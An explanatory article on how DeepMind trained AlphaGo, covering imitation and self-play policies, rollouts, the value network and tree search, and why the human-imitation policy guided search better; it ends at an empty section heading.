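# How AlphaGo was trained, and why its self-play policy guided search worse than its human-imitation policy

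## What was AlphaGo, and what did it have to learn?

DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program worked. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a head start, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Most of its skill came from neural networks, which are mathematical functions that a computer fits to examples. DeepMind fitted them to human games and then to games the program played against itself, and combined them in a search through possible continuations.

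In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an opposing stone or connected group of stones captures it and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points, called komi, to compensate. In AlphaGo's matches komi was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws.

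### Why a computer cannot search the whole game

Go has no hidden information and no luck, so in principle a computer could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move, which is how programmers solved tic-tac-toe. But a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 turns, which gives about 250^150, or 10^360, sequences to examine. Dean (2026), a Cornell lecturer who teaches AlphaGo in her course, compares this in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* with the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Many sequences lead to the same position, but even examining each position only once would take too long, since Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the number of possible positions at 10^170.

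Chess is also too big to search to the end, so Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked a limited distance ahead and scored the positions it reached with a handcrafted formula. Nobody knew how to write a formula like that for Go. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that captures are rare between strong players, so both sides usually have about the same number of stones, and telling who is ahead means judging where territory will eventually form. He also recalled that in 2000 a nine-year-old gave the strongest Go program nine free moves and still beat it.

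That leaves two ways to shrink the search, and AlphaGo used both. A program can consider fewer moves at each turn, or it can stop before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Looking at five moves a turn for ten turns means about ten million sequences, a manageable number. But this only works if the five moves include the good ones and the estimate is sound, so AlphaGo had to learn both to pick out good moves and to judge who is winning.

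### Policy, value, rollout and search in one position

Suppose it is Black's turn in the middle of a game, and Black can take only one of the two most important points, A and B. A is the last empty point next to a lone white stone that has black stones on its other three sides. If Black plays at A, the white stone comes off the board. If White plays there first, the stone connects to the new one, which has open space around it, and escapes. B is in an empty corner on the far side of the board, where whoever moves next will claim a lot of territory.

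A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each legal move in a position. For example, it might give move A 60%, move B 30%, and the other moves the remaining 10% between them. In raw play, a program chooses its move directly from these probabilities, without looking ahead, either by drawing a move at random with those odds or by taking the most probable one.

A value function gives the expected result of the game from a position, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. This value depends on how both sides play the remaining moves. Suppose both follow the policy above to the end, and Black wins 60% of the games that continue from A, 70% of those from B and 30% of the others. These win rates correspond to values of +0.2, +0.4 and −0.4, so the position is worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.2. If Black played B now and followed the policy only afterwards, the expected result would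 rise to 0.4. The policy's most probable move is therefore not the best one here, and a good value function is enough to show this.

One quick way to estimate those winning percentages is the rollout, in which the computer rapidly plays a game from the position to the end. If Black wins 70 of 100 rollouts after taking the corner, the average result is 0.4, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Rollouts have to be fast to be useful, and fast policies are weak. AlphaGo's rollout policy took 2 microseconds to pick a move, against 3 milliseconds for its main policy network, but it played far less well, so its rollouts estimated how a game between two poor players would go.

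AlphaGo combined these pieces using Monte Carlo tree search, a method Go programs had used since the mid-2000s. The program grows a tree of continuations from the current position by running many simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves to the edge of the tree, estimates how good the position there is, and uses that estimate to update the average value of every move along the line. When time runs out, the program plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

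In the example, a search guided by the policy would try A first, because A has the highest probability, and would get estimates near 0.2. Its first few simulations through B would give estimates closer to 0.4. It would then spend more and more of its simulations on the corner and White's possible replies there, until B had the most visits and the program played it. The policy's 60% and 30% are called priors, the probabilities assigned to moves before the search examines them. Priors strongly affect what the search finds. If the policy had given the corner a probability of one in ten thousand, the search would have taken far longer to look there and might have run out of time.

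### How DeepMind trained it, in order

DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves that strong amateurs had made in about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. This network is the imitation policy, which Silver and colleagues call the "SL policy network" (SL stands for supervised learning). DeepMind also trained the small, fast rollout policy on human games.

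The next stage was self-play, in which a program plays both sides and learns from who wins. DeepMind made a copy of the imitation policy and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, a method called policy gradient made the copy's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. The result was the self-play policy, called the "RL policy network" in the paper, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. It has the same structure as the imitation policy and started with that policy's settings, so any difference between the two comes from this stage of training.

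DeepMind then needed a way to judge positions. Ideally, it would have used a value function for perfect play, but nobody has examples of perfect play to learn from. Instead, it estimated the expected result when the self-play policy, its strongest, plays both sides. DeepMind generated about 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner. The imitation policy played the opening moves to add variety, and the self-play policy played the rest.

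The last step was to combine the networks with the search. During a game, the imitation policy supplied the priors, and AlphaGo evaluated the positions the search reached by giving equal weight to estimates from the value network and the fast rollout policy. The search did not use the self-play policy, whose role ended once it had played the value network's training games.

The *Nature* paper explicitly says that the human-imitation policy narrowed AlphaGo's search. Short accounts, including DeepMind's own, tend to blur this. In *AlphaGo*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain that a policy network narrows the search, then say that self-play led to "much better policy networks". Most readers would conclude that the better network narrowed the search.

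### How strong it was

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other programs, allowing each side about five seconds a move. The opponents included Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs, and Pachi and Fuego, the strongest open-source ones. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games. When DeepMind gave its opponents four free moves at the start of each game, AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

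The paper summarises these results as Elo ratings, where only the gap between two players' ratings matters. A player rated d points higher should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games, or about 75% for a gap of 200 points and 79% for 230. DeepMind anchored the scale to the published rating of Fan Hui, the European champion.

| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| GnuGo (an older program, without Monte Carlo search) | 431 |
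| Fuego | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |
| AlphaGo's imitation policy alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, distributed over many machines | 3,140 |

Even without search, the imitation policy was rated above Pachi, a program that ran 400,000 simulations per move. Adding the value network, rollouts and search raised the rating by almost 1,400 Elo points. These ratings are approximate because each one summarizes a player's results against many opponents in a single number. For example, based on the ratings, the distributed version should have won 81% of its games against the single-machine version, but it won 77%.

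The distributed version of AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan Hui held the professional rank of 2 dan, the second-lowest of nine, and had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, four by resignation and one by 2.5 points. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had less thinking time, but both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

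Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much harder opponent. AlphaGo beat him 4 to 1 in a match played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours a side plus overtime. According to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's game-by-game report, Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which commentators called brilliant and AlphaGo answered with a mistake.

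The best-known move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which the commentators thought no human would play. DeepMind's engineers put the odds of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Dean points out that this figure comes from the imitation policy, since that network estimates how likely a strong human is to make a given move. The search chose move 37 anyway, because it can choose a move with a low prior if the simulations that reach that move give good enough results.

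The program that beat Lee Sedol was a later version of the one that beat Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), DeepMind's paper on a still later version, describes the two as similar in most respects, but the Lee Sedol version had larger networks and more training. Its value network also learned from fast games that the whole of AlphaGo, including search, played against itself, while the earlier one learned from games played by the self-play policy. The paper rates the newer version at 3,739 and the older at 3,144, which means the newer one would be expected to win about 97% of games between them. DeepMind's comparison of the self-play and human-imitation policies appeared in its January 2016 paper, before the Lee Sedol match, and concerns the earlier design.

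Without search, the self-play policy was stronger than the imitation policy, winning more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo played better when the imitation policy guided its search.

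## How did AlphaGo learn to imitate human experts?

DeepMind treated imitation as a classification problem, like naming the object in a photograph. The input was a Go position, the possible answers were the 361 points of the board, and the correct answer was the point the human player chose. DeepMind did not use information about who won the game or whether the move was good in this training.

### The games and the network

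Silver and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the Go server KGS, played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's top amateur ranks. Professionals have a separate, higher scale, so most of these players were weaker than Fan Hui. In 35.4% of the games, the weaker player took Black and began with extra stones as a handicap, so these games started from positions AlphaGo would not meet in an even match. DeepMind left out passes, kept the first million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million. Go is the same game if you rotate or mirror the board, so each position supplied eight training examples.

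The network received each position as 48 planes, which are 19 by 19 grids of numbers, nearly all ones and zeros. Three planes marked the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Eight recorded how recently each stone was played, and another eight recorded liberties, the empty points next to a group that the opponent has to fill to capture it. Most of the rest showed how many stones a move at each point would capture, how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and how many liberties the new stone's group would have. Two planes covered ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome a short program can work out. Apart from the ladders, the planes contained little knowledge of Go beyond its rules.

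The network has 13 layers. The first applies small pattern detectors, called filters, to every 5 by 5 patch of the board. Each of the next eleven applies filters to 3 by 3 patches of the previous layer's output. Every layer widens the area that can influence a given point, so by the twelfth layer the result at one point can depend on stones up to 13 lines away. The last layer gives each point b a score z_b, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

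p_b = e^(z_b) / Σ_c e^(z_c)

The version that played Fan Hui had 192 filters in each layer.

At each training step the computer drew 16 positions at random and changed the network's weights σ, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it, by

Δσ = (α / 16) Σ_k ∂ log p_σ(a_k | s_k) / ∂σ

Here s_k is a position, a_k is the move the human played there, and α sets the size of the step. The formula moves every weight in the direction that makes the human's move more probable. DeepMind started α at 0.003 and halved it every 80 million steps. Training ran for 340 million steps and used 5.4 billion examples, or about 190 passes through the training positions. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

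### How accurate it was

Researchers usually score such a network by how often its most probable move is the one the human played. Two early attempts matched fewer than half of the human moves. *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sutskever and Nair, 2008) used small two-layer networks. The best single network matched the expert 34.6% of the time, and averaging several raised this to about 37%. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) used eight layers and reached 41.1% on professional games and 44.4% on KGS games.

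AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves. Silver and colleagues compare this with 44.4%, the best result from any other research group. The comparison makes the jump look more sudden than it was, because DeepMind had already made most of it. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) had reported 55.2% with a 12-layer network, and its four authors, including Silver, all co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. The 57.0% also came from a larger and slower network than the one AlphaGo used in its matches, which scored 55.4%, almost the same as the 2015 network.

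Part of the gap between these results and Clark and Storkey's comes from the input. Clark and Storkey withheld the previous moves because they worried that a network would learn to play near the last stone instead of reading the board. This habit would hurt it in real games, where the last stone may be a mistake. But recent moves are very informative if the only goal is prediction. When DeepMind gave its network only the positions of the stones, it scored 47.6%. Adding how recently each stone was played raised the score to 54.7%, and the other 36 planes together added less than one point.

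A score near 100% is unrealistic because strong players often disagree about where to move. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur and one of AlphaGo's lead developers, took the same test and guessed the human's move 52% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Tian and Zhu (2016) at Facebook got about 57% with a similar network in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, and a later DeepMind network reached 60.4%.

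Calculating ahead does not seem to help much with predicting amateurs' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) started with the human-imitation network from KataGo, an open-source Go program, and added KataGo's search results for each candidate move. The search results made almost no difference to predictions for KGS amateurs of 5 dan and above, but improved the prediction score for professionals by about 2%. So search probably would not have made AlphaGo's pattern-recognising network much better at predicting the kind of player it copied.

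### A blend of many players

The training update explains what the network's probabilities mean. For any move b, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the score z_b is 1 − p_b if the human played b, and −p_b if the human played something else. Take the position with points A and B again, and suppose that 30% of players choose B, the empty corner. On average, training pushes B's score by

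0.3 × (1 − p_B) − 0.7 × p_B = 0.3 − p_B

Training pushes p_B up when it is below 0.3 and down when it is above, so p_B settles at 0.3. The same holds for every other move, so the network ends up reproducing how often players choose each one. In the example, the corner was the better move, but the network still gives it a probability of 30% because players choose it 30% of the time.

Real positions rarely repeat after the opening, so the network has to estimate these frequencies from similar positions. But the principle holds for a crowd of players as well as for one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, with unlimited data and an equal amount from each expert, a model trained this way matches the average of the experts' move probabilities. If it samples its moves from that average, it cannot do better than the best expert. If it always plays the most probable move,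 it in effect takes a majority vote, which can cancel out individual mistakes. In the paper's chess experiments, a model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its top move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain.

AlphaGo's imitation policy is a blend of this kind, so where strong players differ, it gives some probability to each of their choices. In Maddison and colleagues' own network, the expert's move was the top choice 55% of the time and among the top ten 94% of the time, out of about 250 legal moves in a typical position. That makes the network useful for narrowing a search. A later section discusses whether spreading probability over several moves itself helped.

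One drawback of blending is that weaker players count as much as stronger ones. Maddison and colleagues pointed out that KGS has more games by lower-ranked players, so a network trained naively will mostly imitate them. They therefore gave their network the player's rank as an extra input. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 68% of games when they set the rank to 9 dan and 49% when they set it to 1 dan. AlphaGo's 48 input planes do not include rank. Silver and colleagues describe their players as 6 dan and above, which would make the problem smaller, but Maddison and colleagues give the same totals, 29.4 million positions and 160,000 games, for a data set with players of varying rank. If the two sets are the same, AlphaGo learned from weaker players than Silver and colleagues describe.

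Imitation also gives little probability to good moves that few people play. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) argues that chess models trained on thousands of players' pooled games drift towards average play and suppress rare but effective ideas. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on individual grandmasters' games, and a combination of those copies played better than models trained on pooled games.

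Even a perfect imitator would often miss the best move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the moves of strong KGS amateurs with the choices of KataGo, which plays far better than any human. In middle-game positions where the result was still open, the human's move matched KataGo's 39.5% of the time, while KataGo's policy network without search matched 74.0% of the time. Some mismatches will come from positions with several equally good moves, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

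### The fast rollout policy

The policy network takes 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so it would need 0.6 seconds to play out a game with 200 moves left, and AlphaGo had about five seconds for a whole turn. The rollout policy takes 2 microseconds a move and finishes the same 200 moves in 0.4 milliseconds. DeepMind trained the rollout policy on 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, another online Go server.

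The rollout policy is a linear model with no hidden layers. For each candidate move, the program checks which of about 110,000 features apply, such as whether the stones in the 3 by 3 square around the point form a particular pattern, or whether the move saves stones from capture. It adds up the learned weights of those features and uses a softmax to turn the totals into move probabilities. A new stone changes only the patterns near it, so the program can update its totals after each move instead of recomputing them from scratch.

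This policy predicted the human's move 24.2% of the time, less than half as often as the policy network. That accuracy is only a loose guide to how good its rollouts were. Tian and Zhu built a similar policy that scored slightly higher, 25.1%, but found that their program played worse with it than with the handwritten rules from Pachi. They suggested that accuracy is a crude measure because some moves matter much more than others. Clark and Storkey had similarly noted that a program whose policy network finds the expert's move half the time can still play terribly if its other moves are bad enough.

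### Better raw play, worse search

DeepMind also tested how prediction accuracy, playing strength without search and usefulness in search relate to one another. It trained several versions of the imitation policy and played each against the match version, both without search and with each network supplying the priors for AlphaGo's full search. Some versions also averaged the network's output over two, four or eight rotated and mirrored copies of the position, which improves predictions but requires running the network that many times.

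| Filters | Input planes | Copies averaged | Accuracy | Raw games won | Games won with search | Time per position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 48 | 1 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 (match version) | 48 | 1 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 1 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 2 | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 4 | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 ms |
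| 256 | 48 | 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |
| 192 | 4 | 1 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 12 | 1 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 20 | 1 | 54.7% | 38% | 40% | 4.8 ms |

Small differences in accuracy accompanied large differences in raw play. Going from 128 to 256 filters added 1.3 points of accuracy but raised the share of raw games won from 36% to 67%.

The most accurate network did worst with search. The 256-filter network averaged over eight copies won 69% of its raw games but only 5% of its games with search, because it was too slow. In five seconds, a GPU evaluating one position at a time can evaluate about 1,000 positions with the match network but only about 90 with this one. Until a position is evaluated, the search has only rough priors for it from a simpler pattern-based policy. The 128-filter network shows the same trade-off between accuracy and speed, since it lost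 most of its raw games but won 53% with search. That 53% may not be a real advantage, because Silver and colleagues do not give the number of games behind these percentages.

Speed cannot explain why the self-play policy guided the search worse, though, because it has the same structure as the human-imitation policy and takes the same time per position. The closest comparison in the table is between the four versions with 192 filters and no averaging, which all take 4.8 milliseconds. From weakest to strongest, they won 25%, 30%, 38% and 50% of their games without search, and 15%, 34%, 40% and 50% with search. At equal speed, the policy that played better without search also guided the search better, and the self-play policy was the first exception.

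## What did self-play training change in the policy?

After imitation training, DeepMind trained a copy of the network on the results of its own games. The copy started with the imitation policy's probabilities, which show how often strong amateurs play each move. Self-play training then raised or lowered those probabilities in the copy according to wins and losses.

### Learning from the result alone

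Suppose the network plays a whole game, drawing each move at random with the probabilities it computes. The result R is +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. The computer then goes back through the game, position by position, and changes the weights to make each move the network played a little more probable if it won, or a little less probable if it lost. Then the network plays again.

This is crude because every move in a game gets the same score, so a blunder in a won game becomes more probable and a brilliant move in a lost game becomes less probable. These errors mostly cancel over enough games. If a move wins 55% of the time, then out of 1,000 games that include it, 550 push its probability up and 450 push it down, for a net 100 pushes up. A move that wins 40% of the time gets a net 200 pushes down. The cancelling takes many games, though. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms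 for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) found that learning from one score per episode was especially slow, which did not surprise him because the method spreads credit and blame evenly over everything that happened.

The method does have a solid justification, which is that on average it moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected result. Take a single position where the network gives move a the probability p_a, and let q_a be the average result of games that continue from a. The expected result is J = Σ_a p_a q_a. If we treat the q_a as fixed for the moment, changing a weight ρ changes J at the rate

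∂J/∂ρ = Σ_a q_a ∂p_a/∂ρ = Σ_a p_a q_a ∂ log p_a/∂ρ

The two forms are equal because the derivative of log p_a is the derivative of p_a divided by p_a. The second form is useful because it is an average over moves, with each move weighted by how often the network plays it, so the computer doesn't need to know q_a or try every move. It can play one move, see the result R, and use R × ∂ log p_a/∂ρ as an estimate of that average. A single estimate may be far off, but the average of many approaches the correct value. The same argument works for a whole game, where the computer adds up the terms for all the moves.

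Williams called algorithms of this kind REINFORCE. AlphaGo's version was

Δρ = (α / 128) Σ_i Σ_t (R_i − b(s_t)) ∂ log p_ρ(a_t | s_t) / ∂ρ

Here i runs over a batch of 128 games, t runs over the moves the network made in game i, s_t is the position, a_t is the move it played there, and α sets the size of the step. The baseline b(s_t) can be zero. Apart from the factor in front of the derivative, this is the formula DeepMind used to imitate humans. That factor is +1 for every human move in imitation training, while in self-play training with a zero baseline it is +1 for the network's moves in games it won and −1 for its moves in games it lost. Self-play training therefore pushes the network to make the moves from its wins more likely and the moves from its losses less likely.

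### What the baseline does

A baseline is a number that may depend on the position but not on the move the network chose there. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra term averages out to b × Σ_a ∂p_a/∂ρ, and this sum is always zero since the probabilities add up to 1. The baseline does change how much individual updates vary.

Suppose Black is far ahead and the network chooses equally often between two moves, one that wins 95% of games and one that wins 90%. Almost every game ends in a win, so without a baseline, almost every game raises the probability of whichever move Black played, including the worse one. If the baseline is the position's expected result, 0.85, a win scales the update by +0.15 and a loss by −1.85, so the expected wins hardly change the weights and the rare losses change them a lot. The average square of this scaling factor drops from 1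 to about 0.28, and the network needs fewer games to learn which move is better.

DeepMind set the baseline to zero the first time it ran this stage. It then trained the value network, ran the stage again with that network's estimates as the baseline, and got what Silver and colleagues call a "small performance boost". The boost may have been small partly because zero is already a sensible baseline when a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Using zero amounts to assuming that the game is even, which is roughly right early in a game between similar players.

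Later research found that a baseline does more than reduce scatter. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) showed that baselines producing the same amount of scatter can still lead to different learning. With a low baseline, the learner tends to repeat whatever it has already tried. With a higher one, it is more inclined to try something else, and in the paper's experiment every run with the higher baseline ended at the best policy, though possibly more slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) follows up the suggestion that this effect on what the learner tries may matter more than the reduction in scatter. For AlphaGo, the concern would be positions where one side is far ahead. A baseline of zero is low in those positions, so the first run probably reinforced whatever the winning side happened to play.

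### 1.28 million games against earlier versions

Self-play training ran for 10,000 steps and took one day on 50 GPUs. At each step, the current network played 128 games in parallel against one earlier version, picked at random from a pool, and was then updated once. The pool started with only the imitation policy, and DeepMind added a copy of the current network every 500 steps.

Silver and colleagues say the pool of past opponents made training more stable by keeping the network from overfitting to its current self. A network that plays only its latest version may learn tricks that work only against that version. It can also cycle between styles if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 2017 lecture slides on AlphaGo, David McAllester writes that Arthur Samuel saw cycles in the weights of his 1959 self-play checkers program, and suggests that a mixture of old opponents may prevent them.

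The imitation policy was the self-play policy's only opponent for the first 500 training steps, one of two for the next 500, one of three for the 500 after that, and so on. If every member of the pool was equally likely to be picked, the imitation policy was the opponent in about 1,800 of the 10,000 steps, or 18%, more than any other version. So the self-play policy got a lot of practice at beating the network that DeepMind later tested it against.

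Self-play training used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, each with one result. The imitation stage had 28.4 million positions, each labeled with the human's move, which is about 22 labels for every self-play result. Each label also carries more information than a result. A human move identifies one of about 250 legal moves in one position, while a result is a single win or loss for all of the roughly 75 moves the network makes in a typical game. Imitation training ran for three weeks on the same number of GPUs as self-play.

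Self-play training was a short second stage. It could be short because it started from a network that already played like a decent amateur. Players who move at random learn very little from who won, but when two copies of this network played each other, the result depended partly on how well each had played, so the games were informative from the first batch.

### Why training pushes towards a single move

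Suppose a position has three plausible moves, which win 55%, 54% and 40% of the games that continue from them. The policy initially gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For simplicity, the win chances stay the same during training. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the moves' average results are +0.10, +0.08 and −0.20.

The network computes its probabilities from one score per move, the logit, using the softmax formula. When the network plays move a and gets result R, the update raises a's logit in proportion to (1 − p_a) × R. When it plays some other move, the update changes a's logit in proportion to −p_a × R. Averaging over all the moves the network might play gives the formula that appears in Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*:

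expected change to a's logit ∝ p_a × (q_a − q̄)

where q̄ is the policy's average result in the position. Here q̄ = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.032.

| Move | Wins | Average result | Probability | Expected change to logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 55% | +0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.032) = +0.027 |
| Second | 54% | +0.08 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.08 − 0.032) = +0.019 |
| Third | 40% | −0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−0.20 − 0.032) = −0.046 |

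At first both good moves gain at the expense of the bad third move. But a move gains only while it does better than the policy's average, and that average rises as the bad move becomes less likely. If the probabilities reach 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, the average is 0.086, above the second move's 0.08, and the expected changes are +0.008, −0.002 and −0.006. The second move's probability has started to fall, even though it wins only one game in a hundred fewer than the first.

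Once the policy no longer plays the third move, the average lies between 0.08 and 0.10. The first move is always above it and the second below it, so training keeps shifting probability from the second to the first until the first has all of it. Imitation training stops when a move's probability matches how often people play it, but policy gradient training has no such stopping point between 0 and 1 unless two moves are exactly equally good.

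Training slows down a lot, however, as it comes to favor one move. With two moves left, at probabilities p and 1 − p, the expected changes are +0.02 × p(1 − p) for the first and −0.02 × p(1 − p) for the second, and both shrink as p approaches 1. Getting from 50% to 99% takes about eight times as many steps as getting from 50% to 90%. A wider gap between the moves makes training faster: if the second move won 40% of its games instead of 54%, the same shift would take a fifteenth as many steps. So training gets rid of bad moves fairly quickly but is very slow to choose between good ones.

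Mathematicians have proved this outcome in simple cases. Mei and colleagues showed that, when the average result of each move is known exactly, the policy converges to the best move, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of steps and no faster. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the convergence proof to learning from individual, noisy results. With any constant step size, the policy converges to the single best move with probability 1, provided no two moves have exactly the same average. These proofs cover a single choice made repeatedly, with a separate logit for each option. AlphaGo's network shares its weights across all positions, and it trained for only 10,000 steps, so the proofs show the direction in which training pushed its policy but not how far the policy moved.

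The starting probabilities also matter, because each move's expected change is proportional to how often the network already plays it. Suppose human players strongly prefer the second move, so that the three moves start at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The expected changes are then +0.007, +0.038 and −0.045. The second move gains five times as much as the better first move, just because the network plays it more, and the first move's probability falls at first. It eventually recovers, but stopping training early would leave the policy concentrated on the second-best move. Mei and colleagues give a similar example, in which swapping the small starting probabilities of the top two options makes a large difference to how quickly training reaches the best one.

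A different objective would have kept the policy broader. Programmers can add a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Williams described experiments with such a bonus in 1992. With it, training settles where each probability is proportional to e^(q_a/τ), where τ is the weight on the bonus. For τ = 0.1, the three moves end up at 0.535, 0.438 and 0.027, so the policy rarely plays the bad move and chooses the two good ones almost equally often. Mei and colleagues proved that training with the bonus also converges much faster. The update that Silver and colleagues published has no entropy bonus.

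### How much stronger it became in raw play

DeepMind tested the self-play policy without search, sampling each move from its output probabilities. It won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy, a gap of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and ranked 2 dan amateur on KGS. According to Silver and colleagues, the best earlier network trained only on human games, built by Maddison and colleagues, won 11% of its games against Pachi.

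The jump from 11% to 85% against Pachi makes self-play look more powerful than it was. Most of the improvement may have come before self-play started, because AlphaGo's imitation policy was already much better than the earlier network. In DeepMind's tournament, the imitation policy won 55% of its games against Pachi without any search (95% confidence interval 47% to 62%), while Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. The 11% and 85% scores also come from different ways of playing, since Maddison and colleagues' network always played its most probable move and the self-play policy sampled from its move probabilities. Working out what self-play added would require the imitation policy's win rate against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move, which Silver and colleagues don't report.

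The 80% win rate is the more direct measure, since the two networks differ only in training. But the self-play policy had played roughly 230,000 training games against the imitation policy, which was in its opponent pool, so some of its advantage could come from exploiting that opponent's habits. The result against Pachi is good evidence that this isn't the main explanation, because Pachi was not in the pool and chooses its moves in a completely different way.

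Some of the gain could also come from the policy concentrating on fewer moves rather than judging moves better. In the example with three moves, a player who draws moves with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 wins 51.6% of the time. Dropping the third move and splitting its probability equally between the others raises this to 54.5%, and always playing the first move raises it to 55%. Most of the benefit comes from no longer playing the bad move. A player who draws moves at random risks playing a bad one at every turn, so these small losses add up over a whole game. Zhang and colleagues' chess model gained strength in much the same way without any self-play, by nearly always choosing its top move.

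One could test this by sharpening the imitation policy until it mostly plays its top few moves, then matching it against the self-play policy. Silver and colleagues don't report such a test. If the sharpened policy lost by nearly as much as the original does, self-play must have taught the network something about which moves are good. If the two were evenly matched, self-play had mostly taught it to stop playing moves it already considered unlikely. Self-play probably did some of both, since it does both in the three-move example.

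It would also help to know the entropy of the two policies, which in bits is −Σ_a p_a log₂ p_a. The three-move policy starts at 1.52 bits, and its entropy is 1 bit when it splits its probability evenly between two moves and 0 when it always plays the same one. Silver and colleagues report no entropy for either policy. They print the imitation policy's probabilities for one position from a game against Fan Hui, but nothing comparable for the self-play policy. They also don't give the step size for this stage of training, so nobody can calculate the entropy from the published description.

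Silver and colleagues count the imitation policy, which played the openings of the value network's training games, among the "noisier distributions" they sampled from. This suggests that they thought it was broader than the self-play policy, as the theory would lead you to expect, but they don't say how much broader. The self-play policy may have put 99% of its probability on one move in most positions, or it may have dropped the clearly bad moves and kept the good ones at roughly the probabilities learned from human games. These two policies would guide a search very differently.

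## How did AlphaGo learn to judge positions, and was that Q-learning?

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the results of games that the self-play policy had played to the end. DeepMind did not use Q-learning to train this network.

### What the value network estimates

For a policy p, Silver and colleagues write the value of a position s as

v_p(s) = E[z | both players follow p from position s]

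where z is +1 if the player to move in s goes on to win and −1 if that player loses. E stands for the average over all the games that could follow, since a policy draws its moves at random. A player who wins a share w of those games has a value of 2w − 1. For example, AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

Under perfect play by both sides, the value is instead

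v*(s) = max_a [−v*(s_a)]

where s_a is the position after move a, and the value at the end of the game is the result. The minus sign is there because it is the opponent's turn in s_a, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. With no draws, v* is always exactly +1 or −1.

Nobody can compute v*, the value under perfect play, for Go, so DeepMind made two approximations. The value network v_θ approximates v_ρ, the value when the self-play policy plays both sides, and v_ρ in turn approximates v*. More games and a bigger network can improve the first approximation, but the second depends on how well the policy plays. Suppose Black can win a position only by finding one difficult sequence, so v* is +1. If the policy finds the sequence in 20% of games and loses the rest, v_ρ is −0.6. For a better policy that finds it in 80% of games, v_ρ is +0.6.

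This is why DeepMind used its strongest policy, and AlphaGo did play better with the resulting value function than with one based on the imitation policy. The full program with search was even stronger, but it took seconds to choose a move.

### Fitting the network to results

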